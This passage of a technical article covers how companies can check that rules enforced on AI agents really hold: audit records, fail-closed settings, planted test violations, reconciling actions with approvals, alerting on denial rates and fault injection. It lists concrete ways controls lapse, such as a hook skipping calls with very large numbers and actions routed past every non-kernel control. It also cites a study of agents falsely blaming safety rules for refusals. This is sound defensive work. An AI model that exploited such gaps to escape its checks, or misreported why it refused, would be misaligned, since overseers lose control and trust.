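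Proof that a rule was applied is hard to reconcile with privacy. A record that contains every email in full is a second copy of the company's correspondence, and people with access to the audit log may not be allowed to read the mail. *Notarized Agents* stores hashes of the content instead. A hash of a long document reveals very little, but short values such as email addresses need encryption as well, because anyone with the staff directory can hash each address and look for a match.

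Removing details can also make a record useless. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for authorising agents lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, and the recipient of an email isn't among them. An auditor with only those fields couldn't tell whether the mail rule applied. Open Policy Agent lets administrators erase or replace sensitive fields before uploading an entry, and the entry lists the changed fields, so an auditor at least knows what is missing.

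### When the record service is down

If no action can run without a record, the agents stop whenever the record service does. In Shaw's tests, Oathpost began refusing every request within seconds of the disk filling up, and recovered within a second of Shaw freeing some space.

A slow database was nearly as bad as one that was down. When Shaw added 0.1 seconds to each database exchange, only 12% of requests from the agent set to fail closed got a decision. Saving a record takes several exchanges, and the next record in the chain has to wait for them. A company that requires records should therefore monitor the database's response time as well as whether it is running.

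Oathpost also has a setting that lets an action run without a decision. Before the action runs, the client software saves a "gap marker" on the local disk and later sends it to a central collector. In Shaw's tests with three kinds of crash, every action under this setting left a decision record, a gap marker or both. Under the fail-closed setting, no action ran without a recorded approval.

Gap markers suit actions where a lapse does little harm, such as looking up a colleague's calendar. They give the company a list of unchecked actions to review, and an alert on each new marker would reveal a lapse immediately, but they don't stop a forbidden email. Administrators have to choose carefully because gap markers are Oathpost's default, even for agents that are supposed to obey every rule.

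## Finding lapses from outside: planted violations and counts

Decision records work only if both the checker and the executor support them. A company whose tools don't support them can still look for lapses from outside, without relying on the enforcement software to detect its own failures. It can send a forbidden action on purpose, compare the actions that ran with the checker's verdicts, track how often a rule blocks an action, or break the checker and see whether actions stop.

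### Planted violations

A planted violation is a harmless action that breaks a rule on purpose. To test the rule against emailing outside the company, an engineer could set up a mailbox on a separate domain that the rule treats as external:

1. Every hour, a program makes an agent's software send that mailbox a message with a unique number and no confidential content.
2. The program also sends a message to a test mailbox inside the company, which the rule permits.
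3. If the outside message arrives, the rule has lapsed and an engineer gets an alert. If the inside message doesn't arrive, mail itself is broken and the test says nothing about the rule.

Without the second message, an agent with an expired mail password would pass every test.

Antivirus software has had a standard planted violation for decades. The EICAR test file is a harmless 68-byte text file that most antivirus products report as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The file also comes in single and double zip archives, for testing how deep a scanner looks. The testing standards body AMTSO has a web page that starts downloading the file automatically. If the download succeeds, the user's protection is misconfigured or falls short of industry practice.

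*Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010) questions whether the test file suits every purpose people use it for. A scanner detects the file by its exact text, so a detection shows that the scanner is running but not that it would recognise a new virus. Likewise, blocking a plain test email doesn't show that a checker would find client data in a spreadsheet.

Suppose a fraction f of actions goes unchecked at random. Each planted violation then has a probability of 1 − f of meeting a working check. The chance that all n tests do so is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through and reveals the lapse is

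1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.1%, 3,000 tests have about a 95% chance of finding the lapse. The number of tests needed for 95% is roughly 3 divided by f:

| Share of actions unchecked | Tests for a 95% chance | Time at one test an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 hour |
| 10% | 29 | 29 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 125 days |

Planted violations are very good at finding a rule that has stopped working completely, but slow to find one that fails occasionally. How often the tests run also matters when lapses are short. An hourly test will catch a rule that stops working completely for nine hours, but a daily test has only a 37.5% chance of running during that time.

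Testing when failures are most likely can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a 0.1% failure rate comes almost entirely from ten busy minutes a day, when one check in seven misses its deadline. A 95% chance of catching a failure takes about 3,000 tests at random times, but only 20 during the busy period.

A test email can also fail to arrive when the policy isn't working, because the model declined to send it or a spam filter stopped it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) dealt with both problems in its experiments on agent controls. It replayed fixed actions without a model, and before each run it sent one action that the policy had to deny. The run went ahead only if the control refused that action and recorded the denial. The paper added this check because a control can start up before it is ready to enforce anything. Rules that exist only in a prompt can't be tested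 this way, because they need a real model and repeated tests.

### Spreading the tests

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of encountering the fault. But many lapses occur every time in only one product, on one type of machine or for inputs of a certain length. If the mail rule is missing only in Cowork, 3,000 tests from Claude Code will all pass, while one test from Cowork would find the fault.

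A company can list the combinations it uses and test each one. Five products, two operating systems and three email lengths make 30 combinations, so testing each of them hourly takes 720 emails a day. Other differences are worth including because they have caused lapses before:

- whether the session is new, a week old or has just been through compaction
- whether the agent uses a staff login or an API key
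- whether the forbidden text is at the start or the end of a long message
- which rule the test breaks, since one rule can vanish from the middle of a list while the other 249 keep working

Testing every combination of these would take too many emails. An engineer can test the common combinations hourly, rotate through the rest, and run the whole set after an upgrade.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) shows how narrow a lapse can be. Shaw sent the same tool calls to Oathpost's checker by four routes: a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a network proxy and a coding agent's hook. Oathpost's existing test cases showed no differences between the routes. Shaw then generated another 1,360 cases with values that programs often handle differently, such as very large numbers and unusual spellings of addresses. Five of these cases revealed a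 fault in the hook.

If a call contained a whole number of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook never consulted the checker. The hook measured the size of each call with a software library that can't write such numbers, and treated any library error as a sign that the call was too large. Sessions fail open by default, so the call went on to the coding agent's own permission checks, and Oathpost only added one to a counter. If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but gave the wrong reason. Oathpost's developers had previously tested large numbers only through the wrapper and the proxy.

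In Shaw's setup, 77% of the usable cases couldn't go through the hook, including 856 of the 859 about where a request is going. Most of that gap came from the test software rather than the hook, but those rules still weren't tested through the hook. Shaw also found that if a call reaches the checker without a destination, rules about permitted destinations count as "not applicable" and the call can proceed. A company's strict list of permitted hosts would therefore restrict nothing if the checker sat behind an MCP gateway that doesn't pass on destinations.

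Antivirus vendors have the same problem with separate functions, because the EICAR file may not exercise features such as phishing protection and web filtering. AV-Comparatives' *Product-specific AV test files and URLs to verify product functionality* lists vendors' own tests for such features.

### Comparing actions with verdicts

Planted violations sample the traffic, whereas a count can cover all of it. If the executor sent 1,000 emails and the checker approved only 980, at least 20 went out without an approval. But a simple comparison of totals can also miss a lapse. Suppose the logs for 10:00 to 11:00 show 1,000 emails sent and 1,012 approvals. There seem to be more than enough approvals until an engineer matches the entries by action ID:

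| Step | Approvals | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Totals in the logs | 1,012 | 1,000 |
| Remove 30 duplicate approvals caused by retries | 982 | 1,000 |
| Remove 5 approved emails that the agent never sent | 977 | 1,000 |
| Remove 7 approved emails that went out after 11:00 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Remove 8 emails that the checker approved before 10:00 | 970 | 992 |
| Add 4 approvals that reached the log late | 974 | 992 |

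The remaining 18 emails have no approval anywhere. The surplus of 12 approvals had hidden them.

Matching works only if an action keeps the same ID throughout. Oathpost's client software reuses one key when it retries a request, so the checker can return its stored answer instead of recording a second decision. In crash tests of Oathpost's records, Shaw still found 65 actions that appeared twice after the store for rate counters failed. The client had stopped waiting after two seconds, run the action and recorded a gap, and the checker had then recorded a decision for the same action. Both entries were true, but adding up checked and unchecked actions would have counted these 65 twice.

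When logs are delayed, the comparison should use the time of the action and wait for late entries. Uber's *Introducing Chaperone* (2016) describes this method in a data pipeline that carried about a trillion messages a day. Uber counted messages at each stage in ten-minute windows, using a time stored in the message where possible. Some stages used the time of processing instead, which could cause false alarms about lost data. The counts also exposed a bug that had put one component into an endless loop, although neither that component nor the one it was reading from had raised an alert.

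The count of actions should come from something the checker doesn't control, such as the mail server's list of sent messages. If a hook does both the checking and the counting, a session where the hook never runs adds nothing to either total. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can export counts of tool decisions and records of tool results, but both come from the same program. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, explains that a decision event shows whether approval was automatic or came from the user. The event therefore doesn't prove that a company's mail hook ran. Anthropic also offers a more detailed trace, still in beta, that includes hooks. An engineer should first confirm that both decision and result events appear for unattended jobs, since a missing event type would make every action in those jobs look unchecked.

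Toyoda and colleagues used a sensor in the operating system's kernel as the independent counter. It recorded what happened while a test agent performed 15 actions, and they compared this record with the control's own decisions. With both a gateway and the agent software's permission checks in place, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked. A control inside the kernel checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls, so the two arrangements together would have covered 14 of the 15. The experiment used only four of the 15 routes they identified for an agent's actions. Five of the 15 routes avoid every control outside the kernel.

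Finding no mismatches in a small sample proves little. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a defence against attacks on agents, reports that an audit of OpenClaw matched all 37 tool calls with a separate record on the host machine. Even if 8% of calls normally lacked a match, a random sample of 37 would contain no unmatched calls about 5% of the time.

Counts also can't find a lapse in which every action gets a verdict. Gemini CLI's enforcer returns an approval after a network error, so the totals would agree. In Skyvern, each click also gets a verdict, but it is a denial that the software ignores. Checking the executor's log for denied actions would catch Skyvern's fault but not Gemini CLI's, because the verdict there is an approval.

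### When a rule stops blocking anything

A rule that normally blocks 50 actions a day and suddenly blocks none is almost certainly broken, provided that agents are still doing the same work. For events that happen independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them in a period:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the number expected in that period. The chance of seeing none is therefore e^(−λ):

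| Usual rate of denials | Quiet period | λ | Chance of no denials if the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a day | 1 day | 50 | About 2 in 10²² |
| 1 a day | 3 days | 3 | 5% |
| 1 every five days | 10 days | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 every five days | 30 days | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1 a year | 30 days | 0.08 | 92% |

If a rule blocks an action about once every five days, ten days without a block are not unusual. A ban on deleting the customer database may be the company's most important rule, but it might block only one attempt a year, so a lack of blocks is almost no evidence of whether it still works.

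Daily counts can reveal a partial lapse if the rule normally blocks enough actions. If half the machines lose a rule that blocks an average of 50 actions a day, the expected count falls to 25. A working rule would block 25 or fewer on only about one day in 14,000. A smaller lapse is harder to detect. If a tenth of the machines lose the rule, the expected count falls to about 45, and a working rule blocks 45 or fewer on roughly a quarter of days.

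Real denials are less regular than the formula assumes. If an agent tries each forbidden email ten times before giving up, 50 denials represent only five events, and the chance of a day with no denials rises to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Counting each email once avoids this error. Weekends need their own baseline, and the number of actions also matters, because an idle agent produces no denials. Cisco notes that alerts for web services can similarly show a service as healthy when it receives no traffic, and recommends a separate alert for that case.

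A company with many rules also has to avoid false alarms. If it has 250 working rules and raises an alarm when a rule has blocked nothing for so long that a working rule would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same, it can expect about 12 false alarms per review. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 makes false alarms rare, but a rule that blocks one action every five days on average must then block nothing for 46 days before it triggers an alarm.

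Denials can also fall for good reasons. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, the added checks rejected a call in about half as many trials with the stronger model as with the weaker one. A company that upgrades its model might see the same drop without any lapse. A planted violation can show within minutes whether the policy is still enforced.

Planted violations can also give a rarely used rule a known rate of denials. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* warns that alerts can become too sensitive when a service has little traffic, and FAUN.dev's *error budget is all you need part 1* notes that Google suggests artificial traffic as one remedy. The company should count planted denials separately from real ones, because 24 planted denials a day from a working test machine could otherwise hide the loss of every real denial elsewhere.

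The denials should come from the checker's log because an agent's own account of them is less reliable. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) studies agents that wrongly cite safety as the reason for a refusal after a tool silently returns an empty or incomplete result. But even the checker's log would look normal in Skyvern's case.

### Breaking the checker on purpose

A planted violation tests a system as it is now. Fault injection tests what it will do when something breaks. An engineer causes a fault and sends the same pair of emails, one forbidden and one permitted:

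| Fault | Result if the system fails closed |
|---|---|
| Stop the checker | Neither email arrives |
| Freeze the checker so that it accepts requests but never answers | Neither email arrives |
| Delay every verdict beyond the deadline | Neither email arrives |
| Make the checker return an empty reply | Neither email arrives |
| Put the forbidden text at the end of an oversized attachment | The forbidden email doesn't arrive |
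| Add a new ban on the second page of the rule list | An email that breaks the new ban doesn't arrive |

Stopping and freezing the checker need separate tests because software often handles them differently. Copilot, for instance, blocks a tool call if a command hook crashes but allows the call if the hook hangs. The engineer also has to know which control stopped a test email, because if a Claude Code hook reports no decision, an ordinary permission rule might still block the email and hide the hook's failure.

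This approach is often called chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to a set of tools at Netflix that caused failures in live systems. Most recent work on agents breaks the tools an agent uses, not the checker. *AgentCheck* (2026), for example, has 120 scenarios with faults such as timeouts and outdated data, and tests whether the agent reports the problem or invents an answer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) comes closer to breaking the checker, with one fault that makes a guardrail record "pass" for a request that violates policy. The researchers expected this fault to be among the hardest to diagnose from an agent's logs.

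Shaw's crash tests of Oathpost are the most direct evidence on checkers, and they show why an engineer should judge a test by what happens to the actions. When the database or another component failed, the checker refused most requests. Its health endpoint still answered every test signal, sent four times a second, in all runs except those that killed the checker itself. A dashboard based on the health endpoint would have missed this gray failure.

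In the four-route study, Shaw broke the connecting software in ten ways, such as forwarding a denied call or flipping a verdict. The tests flagged all 2,660 cases in which a fault could have made a difference. But when the fault removed a call's details before they reached the checker, comparing the final results revealed only 120 of 217 cases. The other 97 had the same outcome without the details, so Shaw found them by comparing what the checker had received with what the agent had sent. For a mail checker, this means comparing the recipient, text and attachments on both sides, even if the verdict is correct.

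Those faults came from a list that Oathpost's tests were built to detect, so a perfect score was likely. Shaw also made 149 small changes to the connecting code, and the tests caught only 76. Some of the other 73 were harmless, but at least one was not, because two of the routes could have dropped the field that records whose authority an agent acts on and the original tests would still have passed.

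Repeating a test thousands of times can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 125,112 recorded decisions in the crash tests had been independent trials, the true rate of missing records would probably be below about 1 in 42,000. Shaw rejects that reading because records are at risk only in the fraction of a second around a crash, and most types of fault had only five repetitions. Five repetitions without a missing record can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that loses a record in 45% of crashes. Similarly, an engineer who sends 3,000 test emails during one outage of the checker has tested only one outage.

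Fault injection on a live system can let real violations through, so it is safer to start with a copy of the system, then use a test account whose agents can reach only test mailboxes. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) took the further precaution of fixing the model's proposed actions before causing any faults, and it judged the results by what had changed in the target database. The equivalent for email is to check the mailbox for missing messages and for duplicates sent during recovery. After restoring the checker, the engineer should send one more planted violation, in case the test itself has left the rule switched off.
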